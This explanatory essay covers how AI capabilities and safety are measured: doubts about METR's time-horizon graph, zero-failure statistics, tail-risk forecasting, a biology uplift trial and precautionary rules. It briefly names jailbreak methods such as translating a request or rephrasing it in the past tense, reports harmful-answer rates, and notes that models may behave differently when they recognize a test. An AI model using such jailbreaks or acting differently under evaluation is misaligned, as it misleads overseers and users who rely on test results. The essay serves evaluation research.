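Critics argue that the evidence is too thin for the attention METR's graph receives. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. Most of the tasks don't require working with others or using limited resources carefully, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR's original paper had already listed these differences from real work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points to the wide confidence interval on Opus 4.6's time horizon and concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artifact.

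In a METR note, one of the original METR paper's main authors accepts much of this criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes under the older version of the suite, but the author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The author argues that the paper was mainly meant to estimate the long-run rate of progress, which doesn't require precise figures for single models. The author also warns that horizons differ between fields, and that those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

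Naam makes a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on records of research work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates the horizon at an 80% success rate to be about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Extrapolations from METR's data give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The choice of curve can't explain gaps that large, since METR's alternative curves at most doubled the 80% horizon.

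Most of the gap probably comes from the difference in tasks. Real research tasks are messier, and the people who do them already know the project, so they may need far less time than an outsider. Even if METR's horizon is roughly right for its own tasks, it can therefore be badly wrong as a forecast of success in a research lab.

The same records give less support to the claim that progress is slow. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could manage at these fairly low success rates at least doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth in the task length they can manage at an 80% success rate.

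### The long trend and the single model

Overestimating every task length by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, because the error cancels out when models are compared. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, an error as large as the typical difference between people moved individual horizon estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

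The long-run doubling time also stayed at 196 days when METR changed its tasks. This is weaker evidence of a robust trend than it seems, because METR used the same results for the oldest models both times. Recent trends changed more, with the doubling time measured from 2023 falling from 165 to 131 days and the one measured from 2024 falling from 109 to 89.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious, since most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. Suppose those estimates are double the true times, which adds one false doubling to the latest models' horizons. Over seven years with 12 apparent doublings, removing the false one lengthens the doubling time from 7 months to 7.6. Over two years with six apparent doublings, it lengthens the doubling time from 4 months to 4.8. So the claim of rapid long-run growth is much more robust than the claim that growth has recently sped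 up. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short compared with the rest. METR's public data isn't enough to check this.

A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the models' results and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to human time, the result was almost identical to METR's graph after rescaling, so the general rise in ability is better supported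 than its conversion into hours.

In November 2026, METR released new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. For example, models designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Longer tasks should make it easier to find where strong models begin to fail. But timing people on them is expensive, so METR may have to rely even more on estimated lengths.

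## Can incomplete tests show that a model is safe?

A time horizon describes what a model can do, but safety decisions often depend on what it can't or won't do. This is harder to establish, because a model that passes every test case may still fail on others.

### What zero failures allow

Suppose a model fails at a true rate $p$, and an evaluator runs $n$ independent tests on cases drawn at random from real use. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

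$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model has no failures in 1,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. The model may never fail, but the result is also compatible with 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests with no failures.

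Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise mistake a run of operations without complications for proof of safety. They advised using it when $n$ is above 30. With ten tests, the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

If a model has no failures in 1,000 independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. This limit is too low if the tests aren't independent or the scoring misses failures. If the 1,000 prompts come from 100 templates, and all versions of a template give the same result, they count as only 100 tests and the limit is 3%. If the tests are independent but an AI judge catches only 80% of failures and flags none, the limit is 0.375%.

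An upper limit on a failure rate also differs from a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that basing decisions on cautious limits can lead to poor choices. Suppose model A has no failures in 1,000 tests and model B has 15 in 10,000. B's upper limit is lower (0.23% against 0.3%), mainly because B had more tests. But a Bayesian analysis that initially treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an average rate of 0.1% for A and 0.16% for B, so A is the better choice on this evidence.

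Adding several limits exaggerates the risk further, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If an evaluator tests for ten kinds of failure, with 1,000 clean tests for each, the ten 95% limits are about 0.3% each and add up to about 3%. But if the ten failure rates really added up to 3%, the chance of seeing no failures in any of the tests would be far below 5%. The 95% limit on the sum of the rates is also about 0.3%.

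### Uses that the tests leave out

These calculations assume that the tests represent all uses of the model. Suppose they represent 90% of use, and the evaluator knows nothing about the other 10%. With no failures in 1,000 tests, the overall failure rate could be as high as

$$0.9 \times 0.3\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 10.27\%,$$

or more than 100,000 failures in a million uses. Neither reweighting nor more tests of the same kind can bring this limit below 10%, but 300 clean tests of the missing uses would limit their failure rate to 1%, and the overall rate to less than 0.4%.

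Setting the limit on a model's failure rate in untested uses below 100% requires evidence or an assumption about those uses, even though few people would expect the model to fail every time. For example, if the failure rate in untested uses is at most 3%, ten times the 0.3% limit for tested uses, the overall limit is 0.57%.

Safety tests leave out many kinds of use. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note that test prompts are generally short, single messages in English, and that widely used prompt sets repeat the same sentence patterns. They think this narrowness helps explain why simple jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, still work. Translating a harmful request or putting it in the past tense has sometimes been enough to get a model to comply.

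OpenAI's simulated deployments cover ordinary use better, but according to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), they can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a billion messages would contain 5,000 cases. OpenAI therefore recommends continuing to use adversarial tests, which deliberately search for failures. These tests can show that a dangerous failure is possible, but not how often it will happen.

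### Small test sets and fragile set-ups

Common safety test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and Beyer and colleagues found studies that used as few as 40. If a jailbreak works on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. If it works on none of 40, its success rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 7%.

Small technical choices add further error. Beyer and colleagues ran an automated attack on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as numerical precision and the formatting around the prompt. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% when the model had a system message (standing instructions placed before the conversation). Without one, it was 47%. In a separate experiment on a Llama 2 model, mishandling an invisible whitespace marker cut the success rate by 28%.

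A model looks safer than it is when the attack used to test it is poorly implemented, or when the model has been trained to resist prompts from the test set or very similar ones. Beyer and colleagues recommend using separate prompts for training and testing, and regularly releasing new test prompts. They acknowledge that researchers often use small sets because attacks take a lot of compute, so they suggest that each dataset include a small subset for development and that researchers use the full set for their main claims.

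The number of answers sampled for each prompt also matters. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

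The AI judge may account for part of this increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request with only harmless answers would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. The Olmo result suggests that the judge is usually more accurate than that, since 82% of the requests produced no flags. But its false alarm rate could be higher on other models' answers.

Most of these requests may produce a harmful answer only once in thousands of attempts, so even with a perfect judge, the 74.0% wouldn't mean that Llama usually gives harmful answers. Such rare failures matter little to someone who asks once, but a developer whose model answers billions of questions should expect them.

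### Estimating failures that are too rare to see

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a form of reweighting. They create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, collect its answers, and give each one a weight based on how likely the original model was to write it. With $k$ answers, the estimated probability of harm is

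$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of answer $x_i$ under the original and unsafe versions, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is then $0.2/2{,}000$, or 0.01%. In tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so most outsiders can't use it on commercial models.

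Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the tested models. The probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond when other users word the same request differently.

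### Forecasting from the most failure-prone prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set than the one they test. Their method relies on extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, and has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability $p$ that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour.
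2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + c$, where $S$ is the share of prompts that score at least $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to $S = 1/n$ to forecast the highest score among $n$ prompts, and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest probability of failure is 0.001% and the highest is 0.1%. Sampling one answer per prompt would probably show no failures. But extending a line through those two points gives a forecast of 1.6% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 8.3% for the worst of 100,000.

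This forecast depends heavily on which prompts are in the test. If the highest probability were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 8.3% to about 0.3%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this effect, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are still sensitive to the choice of prompts.

To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

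The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were typically off by a factor of at least 3,000. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so even these errors averaged less than two percentage points.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

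Angell and colleagues later made similar forecasts from their estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They randomly put 30% of 7,725 reworded requests in a test set and found that forecasts from that set predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. This check was fairly easy, because rewordings of the same request could appear in both sets, and the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

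Neither study shows that such forecasts work when users' prompts differ from the test prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that both sets of prompts come from the same source, and they warn that attackers may adapt to the model.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make the dependence on prompts explicit in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method generates prompts by a fixed random procedure, keeps those with the most extreme responses, and searches near them for prompts that produce even more extreme ones. If it keeps the top 10% in each of three rounds, and 20% of the last group reach the danger level, the estimated probability that a prompt from the random procedure reaches that level is $0.1^3 \times 0.2 = 0.02\%$.

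Eshra and colleagues used this to study excessively long and repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and the researchers say the estimates do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use. They are more useful for comparing models on the same distribution of prompts.

### AI help for novices in a biology laboratory

Some safety questions are about what people could do with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

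Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that AI had no effect, because the interval includes both a large reduction in success and a more than twofold increase.

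The trial was too small for such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of participants to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual success rate without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Combining results from all five tasks gives a more precise estimate. The estimate is that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% Bayesian interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so the evidence is weaker than the interval suggests. The estimate also covers success on single tasks, not on the whole sequence. Participants with AI reached more of the intermediate steps, which is consistent with a modest benefit.

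The models were from mid-2025 and included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Newer models may give better help, and people may now be better at using AI, so Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of the worst risk from the most advanced models. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so a real project could be much harder to complete.

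### Why a capability score is a lower limit

If a model completes a dangerous task without cheating or having seen the solution, it can do that task, but a model that fails may also be able to do it, because the evaluator may have used a poor prompt, too few attempts or the wrong tools. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation. When elicitation is weak, the score is a lower limit on the model's capability, barring chance error and faulty scoring.

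A test that gives a model one attempt can greatly understate the risk from someone who can try many times and recognize a success. A model with a 10% chance of completing a task in one attempt has a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten independent attempts. The biology trial may also understate risk, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse.

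Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). These methods can include more computing time, better scaffolds and fine-tuning. For example, an evaluator who expects attackers to fine-tune a model should not rely on tests of the released version alone.

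Models that recognize a test may also behave differently in real use, so good behaviour in the test may not carry over.

### Acting before or after proof

Suppose a company wants extra safeguards if AI at least doubles a novice's chance of success. A precautionary rule requires them unless the evidence rules out a doubling, while a rule of demonstrated danger requires them only once the evidence establishes one. The biology trial's combined estimate has an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which neither rules out nor establishes a doubling, so only the precautionary rule requires safeguards.

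The rules also give developers different incentives. If only demonstrated danger leads to restrictions, a developer can avoid them by running small tests with weak elicitation. Under the precautionary rule, uncertain results lead to restrictions, so the developer has a reason to run better tests. But this rule may restrict many harmless models. If a tenth of real use is untested, the evidence may never meet a strict standard, however safe the model is.

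A company could instead weigh the cost of safeguards against the loss they might prevent. If safeguards cost $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$ from a dangerous model, they are worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds $C/L$. If the loss is 100 times the cost, a probability above 1% is enough. Under this rule, the company would adopt safeguards well before danger is proven, but not for every remote possibility. But people may disagree widely about the probability and the loss.

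Developers have sometimes taken precautions without conclusive evidence that a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. When direct measurements are inconclusive, evaluators may try to rule out a danger with indirect evidence, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

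The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supports precaution but leaves much of the decision to developers. It says signatories will often need at least state-of-the-art measures unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. It invokes the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed with the available data. Developers may run lighter tests while developing a model, but they must complete a full risk assessment before putting it on the market.

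The code's safety chapter applies to companies that must meet the AI Act's requirements for systemic risk. Its chairs assumed there would be only about 5 to 15 of them, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Those companies can comply with the Act in another way, according to the site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Companies that follow the code must define and justify their own levels of acceptable risk. Even under a precautionary rule, this choice can determine whether a model is judged safe. The biology trial's combined estimate rules out a threefold increase in success on a typical task but not a twofold one, so the same data would be enough for a company that set its limit at threefold but not for one that set it at twofold.
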